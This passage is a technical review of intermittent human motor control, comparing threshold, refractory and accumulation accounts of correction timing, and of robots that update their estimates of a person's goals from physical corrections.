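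If disturbances are large relative to the threshold, an event-driven controller becomes nearly periodic too. Suppose the internal model leaves out a steady push, so the prediction error grows by 4 cm per second after each update. With a threshold of 4 cm, the controller updates once a second. With a threshold of 1 cm, the error passes the threshold after 0.25 seconds, but the controller has to wait at least 0.5 seconds between updates, so it updates every 0.5 seconds. Lowering the threshold further makes no difference. If a stronger push makes the error grow by 8 cm per second or more, even the controller with the 4 cm threshold updates every 0.5 seconds.

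Evenly spaced corrections in a recording are weak evidence that a person follows an internal clock. Some models assume a clock, such as BUMP, a model of aimed movement that updates at a constant interval. Álvarez Martín and colleagues prefer an event trigger because physiological evidence suggests that the intervals vary.

According to Gawthrop, Loram and colleagues (2014), in *Intermittent control models of human standing*, the model can also look like a continuous controller when the disturbances in an experiment are smooth, which would explain why a continuous model could account for influential tracking experiments in the 1970s.

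### A rival rule for keeping balance

Research on standing has produced a competing model that needs no prediction. A person swaying at the ankles behaves like an upside-down pendulum, and at some combinations of angle and speed the body moves back towards upright by itself. Morasso and colleagues use a model in which active control switches off in these cases and switches on only when the body is heading for a fall. The trigger depends on the body's current state rather than on a prediction error.

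Morasso and colleagues doubt that the brain could predict sway reliably, because the sensory signals are noisy, very small and about 0.2 seconds late. They asked 14 people to stand while balancing a one-metre stick on a bar held in both hands. Median sway, measured as a standard deviation, rose from 0.23 degrees in ordinary standing to 1.18 degrees with the stick. A simulation with two separate intermittent controllers, one for the body and one for the stick, gave 0.25 and 1.31 degrees. They concluded that people may not need a third controller to coordinate the two tasks. They didn't compare this model with a predictive one.

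Gawthrop and colleagues had earlier argued against switching control off entirely. In their simulations, a controller with zero output between corrections produced a regular sway that never died out, while one with a hold could bring the body to rest. Once they added noise, the two controllers produced similar sway. Their stronger evidence comes from muscle recordings, in which the muscles crossing the ankle are very rarely all inactive at once.

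### What intermittent control is supposed to gain

One claimed benefit of intermittent control is that it needs less computation. A continuous controller must predict and respond at every moment, while an intermittent one has the whole minimum interval to prepare its next movement. Prediction is also easier because the hold has already determined which commands are on their way. According to *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control* (2013), intermittent control suits problems where the command takes a long time to compute, for example because the body or the object being controlled keeps changing.

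Another benefit of intermittent control is tolerance of delay. When a person starts a correction, the error they see doesn't disappear immediately. A controller that responded only to the visible error would keep correcting it and overshoot. A controller triggered by prediction error doesn't make another correction as long as the error shrinks as predicted. This benefit comes mainly from the prediction, which continuous models can also include.

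Intermittent control may also make it easier to learn how a new object behaves. Suppose someone using an unfamiliar mouse responds to every twitch of the cursor. Their hand movements then depend partly on the cursor's random errors, which makes it hard to tell which cursor movements the hand caused. If they instead carry out a planned movement without feedback, those errors can't influence the hand during the movement. Álvarez Martín and colleagues argue that this removes a source of bias from the person's estimate of how the mouse works.

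They also fitted the intermittent model to recordings of people moving a mouse back and forth between two targets. It reproduced the variation between movements better than earlier continuous models of the same data. That supports the model as a description of mouse movements, but it doesn't test whether people learn faster by ignoring feedback for a while.

### Reaching with the wrong internal model

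When a movement runs without feedback, the effects of an error in the internal model have time to grow. To assess how serious this is, Gindin, Benyamini and Zacksenhouse (2019, *Effects of model inaccuracies on reaching movements with intermittent control*) simulated a controller that expected a hand and load of 2 kg, when the actual mass ranged from 0.2 to 4 kg. They used clock-driven updates, reasoning that a refractory period sets a minimum interval between updates anyway.

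If the mass was greater than expected, the movement remained stable. The table shows the mass below which the movement became unstable when there was no sensory delay.

| Feedback | Normal sensory noise | One-tenth of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Always stable | 0.5 kg |
| Every 0.05 seconds | 0.34 kg | 0.54 kg |
| Every 0.1 seconds | 0.5 kg | 0.78 kg |
| Every 0.2 seconds | Always stable | Always stable |

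The interval between updates had no consistent effect. Updating every 0.05 seconds kept the movement stable at lower masses than updating every 0.1 seconds did, but updating every 0.2 seconds kept it stable at every mass tested. More accurate senses made the movement less stable in three of the four cases and didn't help in the fourth. With less noise, the controller relies more on what it senses, and Gindin and colleagues suggest that it then overreacts to surprises. The effect of delay was also inconsistent. With updates every 0.2 seconds, a delay of 0.1 seconds made the movement unstable below 0.5 kg, but a delay of 0.15 seconds did not.

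These limits would rarely matter for a real arm, because the simulated forearm and hand weigh 1.5 kg even without a load. Neither intermittent nor continuous control was consistently better. Both reproduced an earlier experiment in which people overshot when their arm was heavier than expected and undershot when it was lighter. The simulations therefore show that intermittent control can cope with a wrong internal model, but they give no reason to prefer it to continuous control. The internal model described the arm's mechanics, and the target was known throughout.

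### A robot that hands over when the fast reach ends

*Planning Human-Robot Co-manipulation with Human Motor Control Objectives and Multi-component Reaching Strategies* (Haninger and Peternel, December 2024) used the shift from fast reach to correction to decide when a robot should hand over control. In an electronics assembly task where a robot arm and a person moved a part together, the robot carried it quickly towards its destination, and the person then guided it into place.

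The robot switched at the point where a person reaching alone would probably start to correct. Haninger and Peternel predicted that point from the target's distance and size, using a statistical model fitted to earlier reaching data. They took correction to start where repeated reaches are most spread out. Until the part reached that point, the robot's stiffness pulled it along the planned path. The stiffness then dropped from 400 newtons per metre to zero, leaving the person free to move the part.

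One operator tried this with a near target and a far one, five times with each. The paths were most spread out near the predicted points, and speed didn't jump at the handover. The spread only weakly supports the prediction, because the robot released the part at that point, which may have caused the paths to diverge. The researchers didn't compare this handover point with a different one or study how the handover felt to the operator.

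The robot uses a model of human correction to calculate the handover point from the target's distance and size. It doesn't detect when the person starts correcting, so it would switch at the same place even if they started earlier.

### Muscle commands that wait for a footstep

*Lambda-Hold Control* (Lee, Lee and Ahn, August 2026) applies intermittent commands to a simulated runner with 90 muscles. A learned controller sets a threshold length for each muscle. A simple reflex then activates the muscle according to how far it has stretched beyond that length and, to a small extent, how fast it is stretching. The reflex runs at every simulation step of 0.01 seconds, while the thresholds stay fixed until the next command.

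The controller issues a new command when either foot lands or leaves the ground, and usually one more about halfway to the next such event. No command lasts longer than 0.15 seconds. Lee and colleagues timed commands by these events because, in their experience, issuing them at fixed intervals forced the duration of a stride to settle at a multiple of the interval. Event-based timing let the runner take longer or shorter strides.

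The controller earned a reward for moving forward quickly without swaying sideways. After about an hour of training it ran at around 4 metres per second, and it eventually reached 4.7. Its movements broadly resembled human running, but its muscle activity matched recordings from people moderately, with an average correlation of 0.42.

A comparison method held raw muscle commands constant between the same events, without the reflex. It earned about ten times the reward of a controller that changed its muscle commands at every step, and the full method earned more than ten times the reward of the comparison method. These ratios exaggerate the difference in running speed, because the reward grows exponentially with speed. Over the same running time, an extra 2.3 metres per second is enough to increase the reward tenfold. The ranking still suggests that holding commands helped and that the reflex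 helped more.

A footstep is a convenient trigger in running, but reaching for a plate has no equivalent event. Lee and colleagues suggest that prediction error could be the trigger in other tasks, but they leave the question open.

### From a person's correction to a robot's belief

These models all describe when a person, or a simulated body, revises a movement. They don't directly determine when a robot should revise its goal estimate, because people often correct a movement without changing its goal. If someone's hand drifts on the way to the plate and they bring it back on course, they still want the plate. A change of goal can also cause a correction, so the robot would have to distinguish between the two kinds of correction. The robot cannot observe the trigger for a correction, since it depends on the person's own prediction and senses.

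The models might be more useful for deciding what counts as new evidence. A robot becomes far too confident if it treats every camera frame of a single drift of the hand as separate evidence. If the person planned that movement as a whole, counting it once and waiting for the next correction would be more accurate. The robot would first need a reliable way to tell where one correction ends and the next begins, which is difficult even in laboratory recordings.

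In a separate experiment, Haninger and Peternel's robot did estimate a goal. The person chose the position on a table and the robot controlled the height. The robot measured the hand's position and speed once, at a fixed 0.2 seconds after the movement began, and inferred the rest of the path and its end point. It then carried out its part without re-planning, and no later correction by the person could change the estimate.

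## What sets off a human correction

In the intermittent control model, a correction begins once the prediction error passes a threshold and a refractory period has ended. Researchers disagree about which condition matters more, and some replace both with evidence accumulation, in which error and noise add up over time and the person starts a correction when the total reaches a bound.

### What each account predicts

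Suppose someone is holding a cursor on a moving target. After each correction the error starts again from zero and grows steadily until the next one. Under the threshold account, the person corrects whenever the error reaches, say, 1 cm. Under a pure refractory account, they correct as soon as 1 second has passed, whatever the error. Under accumulation, they correct when the running total of error over time reaches 0.5 centimetre-seconds. If the error grows at r centimetres per second, the total after t seconds is r × t² ÷ 2, so the correction begins at:

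t = √(2 × bound ÷ r)

With these settings, the accounts agree when the error grows at 1 cm per second. They separate when it grows four times as fast.

| Account | Error grows at 1 cm per second | Error grows at 4 cm per second |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Every 1 s, at 1 cm | Every 0.25 s, at 1 cm |
| Refractory period | Every 1 s, at 1 cm | Every 1 s, at 4 cm |
| Accumulation | Every 1 s, at 1 cm | Every 0.5 s, at 2 cm |

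If people correct the whole error, a faster target should make corrections more frequent but no larger under the threshold account, larger but no more frequent under the refractory account, and both larger and more frequent under the accumulation account. A steady error of half a centimetre would never reach the threshold, but under the accumulation account it would trigger a correction after 1 second.

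Noise also affects the intervals between corrections. An accumulator typically produces few very short intervals and a long tail of long ones. The distribution is roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the intervals form a bell curve. A noisy threshold with a minimum interval tends to produce a cluster of corrections just after the minimum ends.

### A threshold that moves

*Evidence for an Error Deadzone in Compensatory Tracking* (Wolpert, Miall and colleagues, 1992) describes a way to measure an error threshold whether or not a refractory period also exists. Two men turned a handle with the wrist to keep a spot on a target while a computer kept displacing the spot. Whenever the true error was smaller than a set amount, the screen showed the spot exactly on target. If the men already ignored errors that small, hiding those errors should not change their tracking.

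With the slowest target, the men's tracking got worse only when the errors hidden by the computer exceeded about 1.3 mm for one man and 1.7 mm for the other. When the target moved three times as fast, these thresholds were 2.3 and 3.3 mm. When one man sat five times as far from the screen, the errors he ignored covered less than a third of the visual angle they had covered from the closer seat. From the closer seat, he could presumably see much smaller errors than he corrected, so eyesight did not set the limit.

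These results support a threshold, but not a fixed one. If a correction starts when the accumulated error reaches a set total, tripling the error's growth rate would make the error at that moment √3, or about 1.7, times as large. The measured thresholds grew by factors of 1.75 and 2, but with two participants, the match may be chance. Pure accumulation would also include tiny errors, so hiding them should have delayed the men's corrections slightly, though perhaps too little to notice.

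An internal clock fits the tracking data less well. In *Visuomotor tracking with delayed visual feedback*, Miall, Weir and Stein report that five people made an average of 2.26 corrections per second, and a monkey made 1.33. Delaying the joystick's movement on the screen lowered both rates in a predictable way, which an independent clock would not explain.

In 1993, the same three researchers measured the error at the start of each correction. With slow targets, people left errors of up to about 0.7 cm on the screen uncorrected, as if they had a threshold. With faster targets, the starting errors grew, and the largest were close to what would build up during a refractory period of 170 milliseconds. Markkula and colleagues cite this study as fully supporting neither account. The three researchers preferred a threshold inside a feedback loop, which they thought could produce the apparent refractory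 period without a separate timing mechanism.

### The late second response

In *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control*, van de Kamp and colleagues (2013) extended the classic two-signal test for a refractory period from single movements to sustained control. Thirteen people used a joystick to keep one dot lined up with another, which sometimes jumped left or right and then jumped again 0.05 to 4 seconds later.

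The joystick set the dot's position in one task and its speed in another. In two more tasks it set the dot's acceleration, as if the person were pushing a mass. In one of these two, the mass was unstable and tended to move away from the centre, as a standing body tends to topple.

The researchers fitted a model of each participant's responses, then shifted the time of each jump until the model best matched the recording. They took each shift as the response delay, the time from the jump to the start of the response. The table covers pairs of jumps in opposite directions.

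| What the joystick set | Average delay after the first jump | Longest gap at which the second response was late | Extra delay, extrapolated to a gap of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 176 ms | 250 ms | 157 ms |
| Speed | 230 ms | 350 ms | 204 ms |
| Acceleration, stable | 287 ms | 550 ms | 256 ms |
| Acceleration, unstable | 272 ms | 550 ms | 263 ms |

The first response took about the same time whatever the gap, while the second took longer as the gap got shorter. The refractory period more than doubled between the easiest task and the hardest, so it can't be a fixed property of the nervous system. Instability did not affect the period. Van de Kamp and colleagues think its length depends on how much the person has to process. For example, a person steadying a dot by controlling its acceleration has to follow both its position and its speed.

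When the second jump went the same way as the first, the second response was late only in the position task. The researchers suggest that people can extend a movement by adjusting the existing plan, but need a new plan to reverse it. They accept that their method may have missed some delays. If it missed none, a strict refractory account is wrong, because a person who can't respond to anything new also can't respond to another jump in the same direction.

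A strict account also predicts that shortening the gap lengthens the second delay by the same amount. The measured increase was smaller, especially in the harder tasks. Van de Kamp and colleagues take this as a sign that people in those tasks started some corrections to fix their own control errors, without waiting for the target to jump.

### Adding up prediction errors at the wheel

Markkula and colleagues propose that a driver accumulates the error in a prediction. Each time the driver turns the wheel, they also predict how the car's error will fade as the car responds. The model then adds up the difference between what they see and what they predicted:

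change in total per second = k × (error seen − error predicted) + noise

Suppose a driver turns the wheel to remove an error of 2 units and expects to see 1 unit halfway through. If they see 1, nothing accumulates, even though the car is still off course. If they see 1.4, the difference of 0.4 starts adding to a running total. When the total reaches +1 or −1, the driver turns the wheel in the corresponding direction and the total returns to zero. The turn is proportional to the difference at that moment, with some motor noise.

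The model therefore produces a pause after most corrections and a typical error at which corrections begin, without a fixed rule for either. Both can change with the task, which could explain why the earlier tracking data seemed to show partly a threshold and partly a refractory period.

Markkula and colleagues tested these ideas on recordings from a driving simulator. Fifteen members of the public each spent two minutes keeping to their lane on a straight rural road, at an average of 97 km/h. Eight professional test drivers circled a track of packed snow as fast as they could without losing control, at an average of 43 km/h. The researchers then reconstructed each steering record from separate adjustments lasting 0.4 seconds, using about 1.1 adjustments per second for the straight road and 2.0 for the snow. 99% of the reconstructed wheel angles were within 0.33 degrees of the recorded ones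 on the straight road and within 5 degrees on the snow.

Researchers compared two explanations of when drivers make corrections by simulating 30 minutes of lane-keeping with each: an accumulator, and a threshold with a minimum interval between corrections. Both models included random noise, because a threshold model without it couldn't reproduce the widely varying intervals between human corrections. The researchers counted the corrections in each combination of size and interval, then used a chi-squared score to measure how far each model's counts were from those of human drivers. The accumulator fit the human data better, with a score of 451 against 593 for the threshold model, even though the threshold model had one more adjustable parameter.

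The intervals between the drivers' corrections were roughly log-normal. The threshold model made most of its corrections just after the minimum interval, and it did not reproduce the large corrections that sometimes followed a long wait. Among intervals longer than half a second, the drivers' corrections tended to shrink as the interval grew. An accumulator produces this pattern because a small error takes longer to reach the bound.

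The comparison has limits. It pooled all the drivers and used one set of steering parameters for everyone, and a mixture of people who steer at different rates can itself produce a long-tailed distribution. Both models also responded to prediction error, so the scores do not show whether drivers accumulate prediction error or the error they see. Markkula and colleagues tested that separately and found that prediction errors explained the size of corrections slightly better than visible errors did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

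### Later tests

*Steering is initiated based on error accumulation* (Goodridge, Mole and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment designed to distinguish between the threshold and accumulation accounts. Twenty drivers steered towards a line that appeared at intervals on simulated ground. The line's angle determined how quickly the error grew, and the driver's starting position determined its initial size.

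With a fixed threshold, drivers should start steering at the same error in every condition, while under accumulation they should start at a larger error when the error grows faster. If the initial error is raised in equal steps, response time should fall by equal amounts with a threshold, but by less with each step under accumulation. The results favoured accumulation.

The display may have helped produce that result. The researchers had turned the view slightly away from the direction of travel to remove an unwanted cue, which could have made the car seem to drift and discouraged drivers from relying on a single threshold. *Error Accumulation When Steering Toward Curves*, a 2023 follow-up by Goodridge, Billington and colleagues, used curved lines and did not turn the view, and the results from 11 drivers again matched accumulation. However, both experiments tested accumulation against a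 fixed threshold. A threshold that rises with the speed of the error, as in Wolpert and colleagues' tracking task, would also lead drivers to respond to larger errors when the error grows faster.

Evidence from real driving is mixed. Kovaceva, Bärgman and Dozza (2020), in *A comparison of computational driver models using naturalistic and test-track data*, modelled when drivers steer out to overtake a cyclist. Models with an accumulating component fitted recordings of everyday driving in France better than a threshold model did. All the models fitted data from a Swedish test track less well, and the researchers drew no conclusion about which was best there. Steering out to overtake is also closer to a planned decision than to a correction.

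Nguyen and Benderius (2025) studied what drivers respond to when they correct their steering, in *Intermittent control and retinal optic flow when maintaining a curvilinear path*. Optic flow is the pattern of motion that a moving person sees, and retinal optic flow also takes account of their eye movements. The researchers tracked participants' gaze as they drove an S-shaped track in virtual reality. From the eight who completed all ten laps, they extracted 2,084 steering corrections in the bends.

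The sizes of these corrections were roughly log-normal. They correlated most strongly with retinal optic flow 0.14 seconds before the correction began, and with the car's heading 0.44 seconds before. Hiding the virtual steering wheel lengthened both delays by about 0.17 seconds but did not significantly change the number or size of the corrections. Participants always drove the five laps with the wheel visible before those with it hidden, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to the difference.

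Nguyen and Benderius interpret their results in terms of accumulation, but they did not compare that explanation with a threshold. Their analysis gives one typical delay for each cue, but under accumulation the delay should vary, with a large error setting off a correction sooner than a small one.

There are other alternatives to a fixed threshold. *To react or not to react?* (2014) attributes the start of a correction in virtual stick balancing largely to noise. *Bistable dynamics of control activation in human intermittent control* (2014) describes a related model of how a person switches between passive and active control. According to Markkula and colleagues, error and noise together push the person from inactivity into action in both models. If people used a fixed threshold, the angles at which they act would cluster around one value. Goodridge and colleagues cite the stick-balancing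 data as evidence against such clustering.

### The case for continuous control

*Visuo-manual tracking* (Gollee, Gawthrop and colleagues, 2017) contrasts the evidence for refractory periods with the conventional view that people continuously convert what they sense into movement. On that view, noise accounts for whatever a smooth model can't explain. Noise can make a continuous movement look jerky, and delay can give it a rhythm that resembles a series of corrections.

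Suppose a person moves their hand at a speed proportional to the error they saw 0.2 seconds ago. If they respond so strongly that they are on the verge of losing control, the hand swings back and forth with a period of four times the delay, or 0.8 seconds. Each full swing contains two bursts of speed, so an observer would count 2.5 "corrections" per second, close to the 2.26 that Miall and colleagues recorded. A longer delay would slow the rhythm, as it did in their experiment. Their result is evidence against corrections being timed by a clock, but is compatible with continuous control.

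The steering recordings are less decisive evidence of long pauses than they first appear. The wheel angle did not change in 91.1% of the lane-keeping samples, but the simulator recorded it 60 times a second in steps of 0.1 degrees. A driver turning the wheel continuously at 1 degree per second would change the reading only ten times a second, so about 83% of the samples would show no movement. The coarse readings may also have put the continuous model at a disadvantage when Markkula and colleagues compared it with a model of separate adjustments, although the difference was highly significant.

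The double jumps are harder to explain with continuous control. In a linear continuous controller with a fixed delay, the response to the second jump simply adds to the response to the first, and its delay is the same however close together the jumps are. Noise would scatter both delays alike. Van de Kamp and colleagues found that only the second delay grew as the gap between jumps shrank, which rules out this kind of controller for their tasks. A continuous controller that takes longer to reverse direction remains possible, and they acknowledge that they can't exclude explanations they did not model.

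### What the timing of a correction reveals

If people make a correction when their accumulated error reaches a bound, a robot can't work out the size of an error from the correction's timing alone. Suppose the bound is 0.5 centimetre-seconds, and a robot observes two corrections, each 1 second after the previous one. Before one of them, the person's hand was 0.5 cm off course for the whole second, which gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Before the other, the hand was on course for 0.9 seconds and then 5 cm off for 0.1 seconds, which gives 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. One error was ten times as large as the other, but a robot that assumed a fixed threshold would infer the same error both times.

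The robot can also use the size of the correction to estimate the error, because in Markkula and colleagues' model the size depends on the error at the moment the correction begins. The estimate would be rough, since in the version they fitted to lane-keeping, the motor noise has a standard deviation equal to 80% of the intended correction. If the same figure applied to hand movements, about a third of the corrections meant to cover 5 cm would come out shorter than 1 cm or longer than 9 cm. The robot could usually distinguish a tenfold difference in error from a single correction, but not a twofold one.

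Some corrections may begin with almost no prediction error. At the noise level fitted to the drivers, the total would reach one of its bounds about every 1.6 seconds on average, even with zero prediction error. These corrections would be tiny, but a robot that counted corrections without measuring their size would treat each one as a sign that something had gone wrong.

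## Treating a person's physical correction as the signal to update

If a robot arm carries a mug too high above the table, a person can push the arm down. Many robots give way to a push and then return to their planned path, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about what they want.

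The simplest event trigger in robotics is a physical push. The robot keeps its estimate of the person's goals until someone pushes it, then updates the estimate from the push and finishes the task using the new one.

### From a push to a new estimate

The robot first has to detect the push. Without a force sensor, it can compare the torque its motors supply with the torque its model predicts for the movement. If the motors supply 12 newton-metres and the movement should take 9, something outside the arm is resisting with the other 3. *TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) estimates contact forces from torque.

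Friction and errors in the model leave a small difference even when nobody is touching the arm, so designers often add a dead zone, which sets any value below a chosen size to zero. Bajcsy and colleagues don't give a force threshold. In their method, the estimate stays the same when the force is zero. But a real measurement is rarely exactly zero, so without a dead zone, noise would keep changing the estimate slightly between pushes.

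Next, the robot works out the path the person seems to want:

corrected path = planned path + μ × (the push, spread smoothly along the path)

The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path. If someone pushes the robot's arm down halfway through a movement, the path bends most near that point and less towards the ends, which stay fixed.

The robot then scores both paths on features such as closeness to the table, and changes the weight it gives to each feature:

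new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

Suppose the planned path scores 0.4 for closeness to the table and the corrected path scores 0.6. With α = 0.5, the weight on closeness rises by 0.1. The robot replans with the new weights, which can change parts of the path that the person never touched. In one illustration, a push away from one obstacle also makes the robot keep farther from the next.

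Bajcsy and colleagues derive the rule from the noisily rational model, which they apply to whole paths with a penalty for corrected paths that are far from the planned one. They combine this model with a bell-shaped prior centered on the robot's initial weights. After an approximation, the most probable weights are the initial ones plus α times the sum of all the feature differences so far. Here α is the variance of the prior, so a robot that starts out less sure of its weights changes them more after each push.

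The robot stores a single best set of weights, not a probability for each goal. Because the ends of the path stay fixed, the robot also can't learn under this rule that the person wants the arm to go somewhere else. At the kitchen table, a push could teach the robot to carry the coffee lower, but not to fetch the cutlery instead. To choose between goals, the robot would have to apply Bayes' rule to the push itself.

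The rule also treats each time step of a push as independent evidence, so it counts a single push many times. Re-planning limits the resulting error, because the person can stop pushing once the path looks right. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) accounts for how corrections are connected.

### Does learning from pushes help?

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people and a robot arm that carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup, held it too high or took it over a laptop, and participants had to correct it. With the learning rule, they used significantly less force and spent less time pushing than with a robot that gave way and then returned to its plan. On a seven-point scale for understanding what they wanted, they rated the learning robot 5.10 and the other robot 1.70. They did not find the learning robot any more predictable.

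The experiment compared learning from a push with ignoring it, so it doesn't show whether a push is a better trigger than another event. The task was also easier than usual, because the robot already knew which features mattered and the researchers had shown participants the desired path.

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tested how much performance the robot loses by storing only one set of weights. In a simulation with two possible objectives, they compared it with a robot that kept a probability for each objective. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumed, the normalised shortfall from ideal performance was 0.62 for the robot with a single estimate and 0.55 for the robot that kept probabilities.

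More recent methods use the same trigger but interpret the correction differently. Song and colleagues' system uses a neural network to infer which of several task-level intents a brief correction expresses, along with details of the desired motion. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) treats a correction as evidence that the person preferred the new movement to the planned one. The new movement doesn't have to be ideal, so this approach suits hurried corrections, which may only get the robot out of trouble.

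### What the timing of a correction adds

The rule uses the force of a push but ignores how long the person waited before pushing. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) studied whether the delay is also informative. It used recordings from an earlier experiment in which 120 people each supervised a robot arm for an hour. In each session, the arm made 64 attempts to put blocks of four shapes into matching holes of the right colour. Some of its planned movements ended slightly off target or at the wrong hole, and participants could take hold of the gripper at any time.

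The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus. In fact, the arm followed fixed plans and everyone received the full bonus. The experiment recorded 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections, but Wang and colleagues analysed only the first correction in each attempt.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would correct the robot, using seven measures of the robot's motion. A comparison version used only the efficiency of the path, as in a noisily rational model. They ran each test on corrections made in the first 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the planned movement. The seven-measure version predicted corrections better at every cut-off and predicted their timing more accurately at all but the 70% cut-off.

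No single measure explained when people stepped in. Leaving out the path's efficiency made predictions worse at the three later cut-offs, and leaving out how directly the robot was heading for the goal made them worse at 80% and 90%. Leaving out the remaining distance to the goal improved predictions at the first three cut-offs. Wang and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to how far the robot still has to go than to whether it is moving as they expect. The network may also have learned a misleading pattern from the distance.

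The timing of a correction can reveal the person's goal because some mistakes become visible earlier than others. Suppose the arm is heading for the red hole. If the person wants the blue hole beside it, the movement looks right almost until the end. If they want the green hole across the board, it looks wrong much sooner, so an early correction is evidence for green.

Wang and colleagues combined this evidence with where the person first gripped the arm and how they began to move it:

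P(goal) is proportional to P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(grip and first movement | goal)^0.2

The exponents add up to 1, so the combined evidence is never stronger than its stronger part. If the timing favours green over blue by 3:1 and the grip favours it by 4:1, the combined odds are about 3.2:1, whereas ordinary multiplication would give 12:1.

The combined estimate was significantly closer to the true goal than an estimate from either source alone at the 70%, 80% and 90% cut-offs. The combined estimate was worse than the estimate from the grip and first movement when corrections from the last tenth of the movement were included. By then the person was often gripping the arm close to the goal, so the position was already enough to identify it. Wang and colleagues plot the size of the gain but don't state it as a number. They also chose the exponent of 0.8 because it worked best in five runs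 at the 80% cut-off, which may make the combined estimate look more accurate than it is.

Adding timing did not improve the robot's estimate of precisely where it could release a block so that it would drop into the hole. The estimate already used the position where the person let go of the gripper, which was usually very close to the right place, so there was little left to learn. Wang and colleagues think timing might help in tasks where the end of a correction is less informative, but they have not tested this.

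Wang's later work uses 876 corrections from the same group of 120 people. Its method learns from the robot's behaviour before each correction by assuming that the person's opinion of that behaviour was falling, either throughout or after an initial peak. This earlier behaviour was good for forecasting corrections, while the corrected movement was better for inferring the goal. Using both worked well for forecasting and inference, even for people whose data the system had not seen.

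Both studies concern beliefs. They analysed recordings, and no robot used the estimates to help anyone.

### Pushes that are accidents

A robot that treats every push as deliberate will also update on accidental ones. Suppose the robot's odds are 4:1 that the person wants the plate rather than the mug, and the person then pushes the arm towards the mug. If a deliberate push like this has a probability of 0.2 when the person wants the mug and 0.02 when they want the plate, the odds become 2.5:1 in favour of the mug.

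Now suppose the person might also knock the arm that way by accident, with probability 0.05 under either goal. The total probability of the push is then 0.25 if the goal is the mug and 0.07 if it is the plate. The push favours the mug by only about 3.6:1, so the plate stays slightly ahead. A second push in the same direction would put the mug ahead if the two pushes were independent.

A deliberate push can also have accidental effects, as when someone pushing a cup down towards the table tilts it without meaning to. Losey and colleagues therefore tested a version of the rule that changes only the weight of the feature the push altered most. In simulations with a clumsy person, the person corrected the robot in 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 when the robot changed all the weights at once.

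The results with 12 real participants were mixed. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, the robot learned better by changing one weight at a time. When only the height was wrong, changing one weight at a time made the robot better at leaving the angle alone but less accurate at learning the height. Across both tasks, the robot made fewer changes in the wrong direction with this method, but correcting it didn't take participants significantly less time or force.

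### Corrections that no available goal explains

Sometimes the person wants something the robot can't represent. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup and someone lifts its arm over a vase, but the robot's only features are the cup's height and angle. With only those features, the best explanation it can find is that the person likes the cup high, so it holds the cup high for the rest of the movement.

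One remedy is to learn less from a correction that the robot can't explain well. Wang and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Bobu and colleagues that weights each correction by how well the robot's current hypothesis explains it. This is similar to lowering β when a person's movement fits none of the listed goals. If the lift over the vase would normally raise the weight on height by 0.1, a confidence of 0.2 would reduce the change to 0.02.

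The method keeps the robot from drawing a false conclusion, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wants, so the person may have to lift the arm again at the next vase. The robot also can't tell an unfamiliar preference from a clumsy push. Several unexplained corrections in the same place would be a good reason to ask a question or add a feature.

### Telling a new goal from a tired arm

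Force between a person and a robot can also reflect weakness. Suppose someone wearing a robotic arm support stops short of a high shelf. The same movement could mean that they have chosen a lower shelf, in which case the robot should change its path, or that their arm is tired, in which case the robot should help more.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots*, presented a method for separately estimating the path a person wants and the torque they can produce. The robot treats persistent force against the planned path as evidence that the person wants a new path. It passes this force through a dead zone and lets old readings fade, so a brief knock has little effect. It treats a mismatch between the person's muscle activity and the torque they produce as evidence that their capability has changed.

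A gate then divides the credit:

share for the path = (path evidence + 0.5 × E₀) ÷ (path evidence + capability evidence + E₀)

The remainder goes to capability. E₀ is a small constant that keeps the share near one half when the evidence is weak. If the path evidence is 0.6, the capability evidence 0.2 and E₀ 0.2, the path's share is 0.7. The gate gradually moves towards this value.

Nine healthy people reached for targets at three heights, with no weight, a light weight or a heavy weight on the wrist. The robot did not know the target's height and always started from the path to the middle target. The table gives the average share for the path.

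| Weight on the wrist | Low target | Middle target | High target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.573 | 0.489 | 0.617 |
| Light | 0.549 | 0.377 | 0.745 |
| Heavy | 0.435 | 0.402 | 0.606 |

A new target usually raised the share, and extra weight at the middle target lowered it, as intended. But when the weight was heavy and the target was low, most of the credit went to capability even though the target had changed.

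The average tracking error was 0.017 radians with the gate, 0.041 with the same two estimates but no gate, and 0.127 with a controller that never changed its path. The difference between the gated and ungated versions was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Li and colleagues measured error from the path each controller was using at the time, so a controller that bends its path towards the person's arm will score well even if its estimate of the target is wrong. The ungated version also put the three targets in the right order under every weight, so the case for the gate itself is still weak.

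In a second experiment, participants moved a cup before and after tiring their arms. Their estimated capability fell by 8 to 11 newton-metres and the robot's help increased, but neither change was statistically significant. Healthy people with weights on their wrists are also a limited substitute for patients. The capability estimate includes the effect of any load the robot has no information about, so a heavy cup can lower the estimate just as a weak arm would.

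### Lowering confidence when the motion is wrong

A robot can also notice a correction without measuring force. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Intent Estimation for Dynamic Human-Robot Object Co-Manipulation*, built a robot that helps a person carry a 4.5 kg pot. It estimates where the person wants to put the pot and how fast they want to move it, then predicts the pot's velocity. If the person pulls another way, the actual velocity differs from the prediction, and the robot's confidence changes:

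change in confidence per second = d − velocity error

The robot's confidence stays between 0 and 1. It falls while the error is above a threshold, d, and recovers while the error is below it. If d is 0.4, a fully confident robot would lose all its confidence in five seconds with an error of 0.6, and in one second with an error of 1.4. A brief error has little effect because the changes add up over time.

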